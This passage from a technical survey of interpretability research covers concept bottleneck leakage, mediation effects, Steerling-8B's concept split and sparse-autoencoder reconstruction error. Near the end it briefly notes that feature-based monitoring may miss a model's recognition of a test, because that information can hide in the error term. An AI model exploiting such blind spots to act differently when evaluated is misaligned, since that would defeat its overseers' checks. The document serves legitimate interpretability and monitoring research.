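In most designs, as noted earlier, correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged. Marcou and colleagues address this by modelling the concepts and the side channel together. For each photograph, their network predicts a logit for every concept and every unnamed variable, along with the covariances between them, which describe how they tend to vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model revises the unnamed variables to match. With one concept and one unnamed variable, the rule is

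new side-channel logit = old logit + (covariance / concept's variance) × change in concept logit

Suppose the logit for "yellow belly" is 2, with a variance of 1, and the unnamed variable's logit is 1.5, with a covariance of 0.6 between the two. Correcting the concept's logit to −2 changes it by −4, so the unnamed variable's logit changes by 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4, to −0.9. At these central values, the unnamed variable's probability of being on falls from 82% to 29%.

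Correcting all 22 bird attributes raised the model's accuracy from 68.2% to above 90%. A linear classifier that used only the true values of those attributes reached 84.9%, so the model was combining the corrections with information from its side channel.

The update mechanism may not be the main reason the model responds to corrections. Marcou and colleagues also added a training term, based on Espinosa Zarlenga's work, that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been corrected. A model with 500 unnamed variables responded strongly to corrections with this term but hardly responded without it, even though it had the update rule in both cases. No experiment kept the side channel fixed, so the contribution of the updates is unknown. Marcou and colleagues also note that corrections barely change the side channel when the model predicts little covariance between concepts and unnamed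 variables within each photograph, even if the two are related across photographs.

Updating also makes "direct effect" ambiguous. Suppose the output is Y = C + B, where the concept C and the side channel B both go from 0 to 1 when the input changes. Suppose also that when we edit C, the model changes B by half as much in the same direction. To find the NDE, we run the changed input and reset C to 0. If B stays at 1, the output is 1. If B updates to 0.5, the output is 0.5.

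| | Side channel frozen | Side channel updates |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 2 | 2 |
| Natural direct effect | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total indirect effect | 1 | 1.5 |

Both columns have the same ordinary predictions, but the direct share falls from 50% to 25%. If B moved by the full change in C, the direct effect would be zero, even though half of the output would still come from an unnamed variable.

The difference arises because the update adds a route from the concept through the side channel to the output, which exists only when someone edits a concept. In an ordinary run, the network computes the concepts and the side channel from the photograph, and neither affects the other. The frozen version therefore measures how the model reached its original answer, while the updating version measures how much the input can still influence the answer after a user's edit. A small direct effect in the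 updating version shows that users have good control over the model, but not that the named concepts explain its ordinary predictions.

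## Can a model with no bypass still use information its concepts do not name?

In a strict bottleneck, such as Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, the image can affect the answer only through the concept scores, so the natural direct effect (NDE) is zero for every pair of photographs. A zero NDE doesn't guarantee that the concepts' names explain the output, because the NDE is zero whatever information the scores contain.

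### Two birds with the same concept

Suppose a strict bottleneck has to distinguish goldfinches from yellow warblers. Both species have yellow bellies, and their scores on every other concept are equal. The final layer computes the logit for "warbler" against "goldfinch" as 100 × (yellow-belly score − 0.94).

| Photograph | "Yellow belly" score | What the user reads | Logit | Probability of "warbler" |
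|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 0.91 | Present | −3 | 5% |
| Yellow warbler | 0.97 | Present | 3 | 95% |

Switching from the goldfinch to the warbler has a total effect of 6 logits. The NDE is zero and the pure indirect effect is 6, so mediation analysis attributes the whole change to the concept. But the user reads "yellow belly: present" for both birds and cannot tell why the answers differ, because the label hides the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, and the extra information in that difference is leakage.

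Leakage can also make a correct edit harmful. If a user confirms the goldfinch's yellow belly by setting the score to 1, the logit rises to 6 and the model answers "warbler" with 99.8% probability.

A model with many concepts can produce the same change of 6 logits without a weight as extreme as 100. If all 112 attribute scores differed by 0.06 between the two species, weights of about 0.9 would be enough.

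### Early demonstrations

Two papers drew attention to the problem in 2021. In one, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt used interpretability methods to check which parts of an input the learned concepts respond to, and found that these parts did not correspond to anything meaningful. They suspected that joint training was the cause, because it trains concept scores to help predict the final answer as well as to match their labels.

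Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no fours or fives. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were truly "no" for every image, so the true labels would allow only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

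A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it names because it reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it, and this difference helps identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even scores for meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, carried such information.

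Another experiment tested what happens when a concept is missing. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had scores for only two of them. The performance measure was the probability of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. With the true labels of two concepts, the best possible result is 0.875, because a quarter of such comparisons are ties. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept. An unnamed slot added for the third concept did not reliably represent it, and the named scores stayed impure.

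### Measuring the leaked information

Recent measures use mutual information, I, as the completeness score for side channels does, together with entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a predicted score ĉ and the true label c each reveal about the answer y. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

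CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

If goldfinches and warblers are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The label "yellow belly present" reveals nothing about which of the two it is, while the score reveals it completely, so CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than their true labels do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

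Parisini and colleagues show why accuracy cannot replace these scores. Two models of simple three-dimensional scenes predicted every concept and answer correctly. When the researchers supplied the true concept values, one model's accuracy matched that of a final stage trained on true concepts, while the other's was 67 percentage points lower. The second model had been trained with a weaker penalty for concept errors. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was 0.72 for birds.

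CTL is calculated one concept at a time, so it can miss information that the scores carry jointly. Suppose a model classifies birds as warblers or one other species. In both species, the scores for "yellow belly" and "black cap" are each 0.91 or 0.97 equally often, but the two scores match for every warbler and for no bird of the other species. Neither score alone identifies the species, and neither predicts the other, so CTL and ICL are both zero. A non-linear final stage could still identify every bird's species from the two scores together.

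Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by using all the concepts together:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage can be measured as the information the scores give about the answer once the true labels are known. It is 1 bit in the matching-scores example. It can be estimated by comparing the losses of two classifiers, one trained to predict the answer from the labels alone and the other from the labels and scores together. In simulations with controlled leakage, the estimate generally fell as leakage decreased. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value, so a small positive estimate may also be error.

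A simpler measure, the LEAK score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), compares how accurately learned and true concepts predict the answer. It orders the concepts from least to most related to the answer, tests growing subsets of them, and averages the scaled gaps where the learned concepts do better. The paper illustrates leakage with a "young" concept that encodes the name of a basketball team and so helps a model answer "male".

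These measures all depend on the human labels. If an annotator misses a yellow belly and the model detects it, the score contains more information about the species than the label does. The measures count this as leakage, even though the score represents exactly the named concept. They also don't show whether the final stage uses the extra information.

### The cost of removing leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured specific kinds of unwanted information. For a property n that is not among the concepts, such as an object's position, their uncertainty reduction ratio is

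URR = I(n; z | c) / H(n)

where z is the vector of concept activations. In pictures of a robot arm holding an object, a standard bottleneck's activations removed 28% of the uncertainty about properties that were relevant to the answer but not named, compared with 35% in an ordinary network. They even removed 7% of the uncertainty about a property irrelevant to the task.

To prevent this, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each activation towards a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Small differences between two birds with the same concept then increase the training loss. With the strongest penalty, the measured leakage in the robot pictures fell to zero, while accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Both versions predicted every concept correctly, so the model had relied on information outside the concept labels to classify three quarters of the pictures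 correctly, even though it had no bypass.

The effect was much smaller for birds. With about half the attribute groups as concepts, the strongest penalty lowered the ratio from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. These concepts already gave more information about the answer, so the model had less to gain from leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such losses of accuracy are a reason to accept some leakage. He calls leakage benign if it supplies the information missing from the concepts and stays separate from the part of each concept that a user edits. A strict bottleneck with one score per concept cannot easily keep them separate, because overwriting the score also overwrites whatever else it encodes. In the goldfinch example, an edit destroys the only information that distinguishes the two species.

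His main evidence therefore comes from a model with 500 unnamed activations beside 22 bird attributes. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck trained to prevent leakage. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five activations with the largest weights, almost as many as two leak-free models trained from different random starting points (4.45). This shows that the concepts kept their importance, but not that the unnamed activations had little influence, because hundreds of smaller weights can add up to a large effect.

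### A separate effect for each concept

Leakage measures describe what the scores contain. Finding which concepts move the output requires dividing the indirect effect among them. Natural effects are poorly suited to this when only recorded data are available, because a concept that influences another can act as a recanting witness, a problem that *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) describes.

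Interventional effects avoid the problem by asking about groups instead of individuals. Instead of giving a photograph the concept value it would have had under another exposure, we draw a value at random from photographs with that exposure. In 2017, the statisticians Stijn Vansteelandt and Rhian Daniel extended this idea to several mediators, as *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) describes. The total effect then has three parts:

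total effect = direct effect + Σ_j (indirect effect through concept j) + remainder

- For the direct effect, we switch the input while drawing all the concepts together from baseline photographs. In a strict bottleneck this is zero.
- For the indirect effect through concept j, we draw that concept from changed photographs instead of baseline ones, while drawing the other concepts separately from baseline photographs.
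- The remainder contains what the separate effects miss because concepts vary together or interact.

Suppose a model answers "goldfinch" exactly when "yellow belly" and "black cap" are both present. In baseline photographs, each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, so the model answers "goldfinch" for 25% of them. In changed photographs, each is still present half the time, but they always occur together, so the model answers "goldfinch" for 50%. The total effect is 25 percentage points. Drawing only one concept from the changed photographs leaves it present half the time and independent of the other, so both indirect effects are zero and the remainder is the full 25 points.

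*Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) separates this "mutual dependence" from the rest of the remainder. If the outcome follows a linear model with interaction terms and the mediators are normally distributed, mutual dependence matters only when the mediators interact and the exposure changes how they vary together. Without interactions, the effect through concept j is the exposure's effect on the concept multiplied by the concept's effect on the outcome.

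This approach does not require a causal order among the concepts. If one concept influences another, the effect through the second includes any path that reaches it through the first. The effects are also well defined when the concepts share a hidden common cause. This suits a concept layer, where the network usually computes all the scores in parallel from the same earlier activations.

### Training a model on mediation effects

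Rountree and colleagues turned these effects into a training objective. Their model adds two parts to a frozen network: a concept encoder, which produces one vector per concept, and an attention layer, which computes the output from those vectors. A vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent how the concept appears in that context. For instance, the vector for "climb" might point in different directions for a steep and a shallow climb.

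Training rewards three properties besides accurate outputs and concepts. Let h be the final stage, M the concept vectors for an input, and Δ_j the change in output when we start with all vectors at zero and switch on only concept j.

| Property | Training penalty | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | For each absent concept, ‖h(M with concept j switched to "present") − h(M)‖² | Absent concepts have no effect |
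| Sufficiency | ‖h(0) + Σ Δ_j over present concepts − expert's output‖² | Present concepts reproduce the expert's output |
| Independence | ‖[h(M) − h(0)] − Σ Δ_j over all concepts‖² | Separate effects add up to the joint effect |

An optional fourth penalty prevents a few present concepts from accounting for the whole effect. A separate network generates the "present" vectors for the necessity penalty.

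Requiring concept effects to add up can conflict with the necessity penalty. If effects added up for every possible combination of concepts, switching on an absent concept would change the output by as much as that concept contributes when it is present. The necessity penalty pushes that change towards zero. A model can satisfy both only if effects add up for combinations in the data and any extra concept has no effect, so a user who switched on an absent concept would see no change.

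To evaluate the model, the researchers use matched inputs. In the aircraft task, a pursuing aircraft follows a leader, and the concepts are "lead pursuit" (nose pointing ahead of the leader), "lag pursuit" (nose pointing behind it), "climb" and "dive". One comparison works as follows:

1. Collect states labelled "lead pursuit, climb" and states labelled "lead pursuit, dive".
2. For a given test state, draw similar states from both collections.
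3. Start with concept vectors from the climbing states and replace them with vectors from the diving states, one concept at a time. Replace "climb" and "dive" together, because exactly one of them is present in any real state.
4. Record each change in the output, then average over states, matches and orders of replacement.

Averaging over every order divides interactions evenly among the concepts involved. The reported figure is the share of the summed effect sizes that belongs to concepts labelled present:

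| Model | Aircraft | Driving game | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design with the mediation penalties | 94.5% | 89.8% | Not tested |
| New design without them | 88.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Earlier wrapper (CW-Net) | 50.0% | 33.1% | Not tested |
| Standard concept bottleneck | Not tested | Not tested | 41.6% |

The earlier wrapper's shares match an even spread across the concepts, since two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present at a time. Yet it identified the aircraft concepts with 91.2% and 98.2% accuracy, so concept accuracy is again weak evidence of what drives the output. Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, which accounts for 38 of the 44.5 points on the aircraft task. The mediation penalties account for about 6.

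### What these shares measure

The method scores a concept only in comparisons where its own label stays the same, so the aircraft figure means something narrower than "present concepts cause 94.5% of the output". For "lead pursuit", the method measures how far that concept's vector moves the output when "climb" changes to "dive". A vector that encoded only "lead pursuit is present" would not change, so its effect would be zero.

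The measured effects therefore come from differences within a concept that its yes-or-no label does not describe. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because lead pursuit can look different in a dive, while others may leak information about the dive itself. The differences affect the output mainly through present concepts, as the 94.5% shows, but they may not match the concepts' names.

In the driving game, exactly one of "straight", "left" and "right" is present, so the present concept's label changes in every comparison. The method then assigns that concept the joint effect of the two concepts that swap labels, so the driving and aircraft shares are not directly comparable.

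The method is more informative about a placebo, a control concept that should not matter. In one version of the aircraft model without the mediation penalties, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect, even though the model identified the real concepts with 95.7% and 99.4% accuracy and its direct effect was zero by construction. With the penalties, the placebo still carried 28.2% of the effect.

With a larger encoder, the aircraft model's present concepts carried 97.3% of the effect. Making 10% of the training concept labels wrong reduced this share to 71.6%, although accuracy on the pursuit concepts barely changed, from 96.4% to 96.2%. Removing 90% of the labels reduced the share only to 93.3%.

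A likely reason is that noisy labels keep the estimates for absent concepts above zero. If one label in ten is wrong, the best estimate for a concept that looks absent is about 0.1, so its vector keeps some length and can still influence the output. Rounding 0.1 to "absent" gives the right label, so accuracy doesn't reveal the change. This adds to the errors that noisy labels cause when researchers estimate effects from recorded data.

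### When an absent concept affects the answer

The bird attributes have no mutually exclusive alternatives to swap, so the researchers instead set each concept to absent in turn and measured how much the output changed. In the standard bottleneck, concepts labelled absent accounted for 58.4% of the summed changes.

The absent attributes' 58.4% share of the effect is less serious than it sounds, because only about 7 of the 112 attributes are present in a typical photograph. If the effect were spread evenly across all attributes, the present ones would account for about 6% of it, but they accounted for 41.6%. On average, each present attribute had about eleven times the effect of an absent one. If all concepts had equal weights and present ones scored 1, an average score of 0.09 on the absent ones would produce the 58.4%.

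The comparison with the new design is also uneven. Rountree and colleagues gave concept accuracy a training weight of 1.0 in their model and 0.01 in the standard bottleneck, although they describe the comparison as isolating the architecture. Parisini and colleagues identified weak concept supervision as one of the main causes of leakage. The frozen network beneath the new design had been trained on about 80% of the test images, so the design's 99.6% concept accuracy may not carry over to new photographs.

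An effect through an absent concept is not always a fault, because absence can be evidence. The lack of red plumage, for example, is a good reason to rule out a male cardinal. Suppose a model computes

goldfinch score = 3 × yellow − 4 × red

and a photograph has scores of 0.95 for yellow and 0.10 for red. Setting yellow to zero changes the output by 2.85, and setting red to zero changes it by 0.40, so the absent concept gets 12% of the effect. If the red score were exactly zero, its share would also be zero. Yet the absence of red would still matter, because switching red on would lower the goldfinch score from 2.85 to −1.15.

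The bird measure therefore counts the influence of scores above zero that the model gives to concepts labelled absent, not the legitimate use of absence. Such scores can have several causes. A score of 0.4 may reflect reasonable doubt about a belly hidden behind a branch. A score near 1 may be correct if the bird has an attribute its species usually lacks, since the labels describe species instead of individual photographs. But if scores of 0.03 and 0.09 reliably separate two species that both lack the attribute, the model is using information that the concept's name does not describe.

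The necessity penalty, by contrast, discourages the legitimate use of absence. It trains the model not to change its output when an absent concept becomes present, so a model that fully satisfied it would still answer "goldfinch" after a user switched on red plumage. The bird models did not use this penalty. The penalty makes more sense for the aircraft, where the presence of either "climb" or "dive" already implies the absence of the other.

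One way to distinguish leakage from legitimate use of a concept's absence is to round every score to 0 or 1 and run the final stage again. Rounding keeps the evidence from absence, because "no red plumage" is still 0, but removes the difference between 0.03 and 0.09. It also removes legitimate uncertainty, and a final stage trained on unrounded scores may handle rounded ones badly, so a fair test should include a final stage retrained on rounded scores. Even then, good accuracy would not prove that the names are right, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

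## How much of a language model's output lies outside its named features?

A language model deals with far more subjects than a bird classifier, so a list of concepts written in advance will miss much of what it uses. Steerling-8B, a language model that Madsen and colleagues trained with a built-in concept layer, therefore has unnamed features as well as named ones. For most other models, researchers look for features after training and then describe them. Both approaches leave an unnamed remainder that affects the output.

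### Splitting a word's score in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B splits its final hidden vector, h, into known concepts, unnamed features and a residual, and a linear final step turns each part into a separate contribution to every word's score. To make the split, one small network estimates from h how active each of 33,732 known concepts is, and another does the same for 101,196 unnamed features. Weighting each one's learned vector by its activation and adding them up gives a known part, k, and an unnamed part, u. The residual is whatever remains:

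ε = h − k − u

Suppose the model is choosing between "Paris" and "London":

| Source | "Paris" | "London" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Unnamed features | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The named features supply 71% of the score for "Paris". But they raise the score for "London" by the same amount, as a concept like "European capitals" might, so they do not explain why the model prefers "Paris". That preference comes entirely from the unnamed features and the residual. To explain a choice between two words, we should therefore measure how much the named features, the unnamed features and the residual each contribute to the difference between the words' scores.

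Madsen and colleagues summarise the split with a measure called concept contribution:

(|known| + |unnamed|) / (|known| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

For "Paris" this is 6.5/7, or 93%. The measure counts both known concepts and unnamed features as concepts, so it would still be 93% if the unnamed features contributed all 6.5. The average over held-out text was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a further stage on a different mix of data, and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. In the last version, the residual therefore accounts for about 11% of the contributions by size, and the named share is at most about 89%.

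One of the paper's experiments shows how strongly the unnamed features influence this measure. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters and the same list of known concepts, storing the vectors of the unnamed features in full gave a concept contribution of about 0.90, while compressing them gave about 0.80.

The boundary between the named and unnamed parts also became less clear during instruction training. A measure of the information they share rose from 1.546 to 2.863, although training penalised such overlap. When both parts carry the same information, the split between them depends partly on how training happened to divide that information.

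### Does the residual disappear in larger models?

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models, using up to about a thousand times as much compute as the smallest required, and found that concept contribution tended to rise with compute. They fitted two curves to the results for models of Steerling-8B's type. One used only total compute and levelled off at 1.0, which implies that the residual would eventually vanish. The other treated model size and amount of training text separately and levelled off at 0.864, which implies that a residual of about 14% would remain.

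The first curve predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B and the second predicted 0.844. The measured value, 0.876, was slightly closer to the second prediction. The second curve also fitted the small models better, explaining 88% of the variation compared with 50% for the first. These results support the claim that the residual shrinks with scale, but not that it disappears.

A designer can also leave out the residual entirely. In another experiment at the smaller scale, the researchers trained one model with the residual and one without it. Leaving it out raised concept contribution to 1.0 by construction, but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, from 0.36 to about 0.31. Guessing among the four options gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

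This experiment shows how much the residual helps during training, but not how much the finished Steerling-8B relies on it, because a model trained without a residual can adapt to its absence. To measure that reliance, we would have to replace the residual in the finished model and see how its predictions change.

### A share of a score is not an effect

The split describes a single run, whereas a mediation effect compares two. Suppose we change the prompt and record the contributions to "Paris" again:

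| Source | Original prompt | Changed prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| Unnamed features | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Residual | 0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Score | 7.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The known concepts supplied most of the original score, but their contribution rose while the score fell. If we treat the known concepts as the concept layer, the natural direct effect (NDE) is −2.4 and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is +0.4. The contributions add up, so there is no interaction and we can read both effects from two ordinary runs without a hybrid pass. Averaging such differences over many pairs of prompts would measure the bypass much more directly than concept contribution does.

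Even these effects cover only the last step, because Steerling-8B does most of its computation in the 32 transformer layers before its concept layer. If the model works out in its middle layers which country a question is about, the concept layer may show "France" as active without showing how the model identified it. The split can therefore show which concepts support the final answer, but not whether the model reasoned with those concepts to reach it. It also covers only one position at a time, while a word the model has already written can influence later words through all 32 layers.

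An edit to this layer is meaningful only if the residual, ε, is held fixed. Because ε is whatever k and u leave over, the three parts always add up to h, and the model's output is the same as if h had gone straight to the final step. Suppose a user switches off a concept that contributes 3 points to the score for "Paris". If the residual keeps its old value, the score falls by 3. If the model recomputes the residual from the same h, the residual grows by the amount removed and the score does not change.

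Madsen and colleagues did test interventions, but at earlier layers. They added a concept's vector to the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards and had another language model rate, from 0 to 2, how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept. After the main training run, the average rating was 1.07, compared with 0.91 when they put the concept in the prompt instead. But the method worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third did not become active at any strength. The next training stage included training the model to respond to such injections, which raised the average rating to 1.25.

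These results are good evidence that many of the concept vectors can steer the text toward the concepts they are named after. But they do not isolate the effect of the named concepts, because adding a vector at an earlier layer can also change the unnamed features and the residual.

### Reconstruction error as a bypass

Most language models have no built-in concept layer, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder on their activations and treat its features as the concepts. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* (2026) describes a common version that computes a value for every feature, keeps only the largest few and rebuilds the activation from those. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* writes the activation x as decode(a) + e, where a holds the feature values and e is the reconstruction error, so that researchers can alter the features and the error separately.

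A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the output. Suppose the true activation is (3.0, 1.0) and the reconstruction is (2.8, 0.6), so the error is (0.2, 0.4). The error's squared length is only 2% of the activation's. But if the later layers compute the first number plus five times the second, the output is 8.0, of which the features supply 5.8 and the error supplies 2.2, or 28%.

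The error is a bypass because it also depends on the prompt. When we switch from a baseline prompt x′ to a changed prompt x, there are several ways to treat it:

| Activation passed to the later layers | What the run shows |
|---|---|
| decode(a(x′)) + e(x) | The natural direct effect, when compared with the baseline run |
| decode(a(x)) + e(x′) | The pure indirect effect, when compared with the baseline run |
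| decode(a(x)) alone | Whether the features are enough to reproduce the behaviour |

The last run is the "proxy" model in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens*. Its output may differ from the original because the error carried useful information or because the later layers respond badly to an activation without any error. The hybrid runs keep a natural error vector but combine it with features from another prompt, so they can also put the network in an unusual state.

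These runs assume that the autoencoder covers the whole residual stream at that layer, at every position. If it covers only what one layer adds to the stream, information can also bypass it through the skip connection.

### What the error contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that part of the error is something other than rare, unlearned features that a larger dictionary might eventually capture. The study split the error into a part that a linear function of the original activation can predict and a part that it cannot, then trained new autoencoders on each.

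The autoencoder trained on the non-linear part reconstructed it less well and produced features that were harder to interpret. The size of this part was also harder to predict from the activation, which the researchers took as a sign that it may contain fewer unlearned features. If so, adding more features of the same kind would mainly help with the linear part. The interpretability experiment used one layer of one model, so the results may differ elsewhere.

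The linear part may contain concepts that the model uses but the named features miss, and the non-linear part may still change the output. We can measure how much each part contributes to a given behaviour only by intervening on the model.

### When an explanation contains error nodes

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses diagrams to explain how a model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The nodes are features, plus one node for each autoencoder's error. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, measured from layer 2 onwards.

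However, a feature is one direction with one value, while an error node is a whole vector that may carry many kinds of information, so the two are not comparable. The study therefore also measured performance after removing all the error nodes, and after removing only those for the attention and feed-forward layers. These tests are more relevant to an explanation in words, because a circuit of 90 named features and 5 error nodes may depend mostly on the errors.

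Small circuits also leave out many features that change slightly. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. Each of these could receive a non-zero score before the researchers chose which to keep. If the smaller circuit is the explanation, the features they dropped are also part of the bypass.

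Feed-forward layers make circuits of features hard to trace. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a sparse autoencoder's feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear response. They instead use transcoders, which predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input through a small number of active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself. This makes the connections between features easier to follow, but the prediction still has some error.

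### Replacement and completeness scores

Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as finding interpretable features and then working out how they interact. Its attribution graphs do this for a single prompt using transcoder features. The nodes are input words, features, errors and output words, and each connection's weight is how much one node contributes to another. An error node has no incoming connections, because the graph does not explain where the error came from.

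Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on errors. To calculate them, we scale the absolute weights of the connections into each node so that they add up to 1.

- The replacement score is the share of the total path weight reaching the output that starts at the input words instead of at an error. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it.
- The completeness score is the share of incoming weight that comes from input words or features instead of errors, with more influential nodes counting for more.

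Suppose an output word gets 80% of its input from feature F and 20% from an error. F gets 75% of its own input from a word in the prompt and 25% from another error. The path from the prompt to the output has a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The paths from the two errors have weights of 0.20 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The replacement score is therefore 60%.

For the completeness score, the output has an influence of 1 and F has an influence of 0.8:

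(1 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 78%

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit for a feature that explains most of the output, even if we cannot fully explain that feature. The replacement score requires an unbroken chain of features from the prompt to the answer, so errors at successive steps compound. If each of five steps lost 10% to errors, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the path weight would trace back to the prompt.

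The replacement score uses absolute weights from one prompt, so paths that cancel each other both count in full. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that the natural direct effect is 40% of the total effect. The graph also keeps the model's attention pattern fixed, so if a change to the prompt makes the model attend to different words, the graph omits the effect of that shift. Testing the explanation still requires altering the features in the original network, where later components may compensate for the change.

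### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A paper may report that its features "explain" 90% of something, and the meaning depends on what that something is.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | Compare the reconstruction with the original activations | Whether the model uses the reconstructed part |
| Behaviour recovered | Remove the error and compare the model's predictions | Whether the features mean what their names say |
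| Effect carried by validated names | Predict the features' values from their descriptions, insert those values, and measure the effect | How the model computes the features |

The share of variance an autoencoder captures can differ completely from the share of behaviour it captures. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, one with 95% of the variance and one with 5%, and only the smaller part affects the next word. An autoencoder that reconstructs the larger part perfectly and ignores the smaller one captures 95% of the variance but none of the effect on the next word. Mueller and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as correlational because interventions are needed to establish whether their features affect the output.

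The share of a model's behaviour that its named features recover depends on the baseline used for comparison. Researchers often measure this share with the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally and 2.2 when the later layers receive only the activations reconstructed from the named features. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 12.0, the reconstruction recovers (12.0 − 2.2)/(12.0 − 2.0) = 98% of the lost performance. If replacing the activations with their average raises the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction recovers 90%.

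A score of 98% can still mean a serious loss of ability. In the ordinary language models that Madsen and colleagues trained for comparison, the best achievable loss was proportional to compute^(−0.060). On that curve, an increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 corresponds to cutting the training compute to about a fifth. Bushnaq (2024) made this argument about the autoencoders of the time in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimating that inserting a single one usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Replies agreed that comparisons with zeroed activations give misleadingly large numbers, but noted that the right scaling curve is hard to find.

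An explanation in words needs the third quantity, which good reconstruction does not guarantee. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The whole explanation is readable, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful or interpretable explanations. The researchers found that the texts became more informative during training, and they checked examples with independent methods. As with any autoencoder, the part of the activation that is not reconstructed remains as an error vector.

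The tolerable error depends on the use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models, towards uses such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. A single well-tested feature may be enough to show that a model recognised a test. If no such feature was active, it is much riskier to conclude that the model did not recognise the test, since that information may be in the error.

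### Do neurons remove the error?

Researchers can avoid reconstruction error by using the network's own neurons as features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The layer's contribution is therefore an exact sum over its neurons, apart from any constant term. *Sparse Feature Circuits* likewise has no error nodes when it uses neurons.

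Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers largely misread this problem, and that training an autoencoder means studying an approximation of a network that is itself readable. Two studies from November 2026 support part of this view.

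Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two subjects that seem unrelated, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it raises the score of "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John", so even a readable neuron can have a name that misses its effect on the output.

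In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its feed-forward neurons for each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations in each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%, so an explanation can leave out most activations with little effect on the loss.

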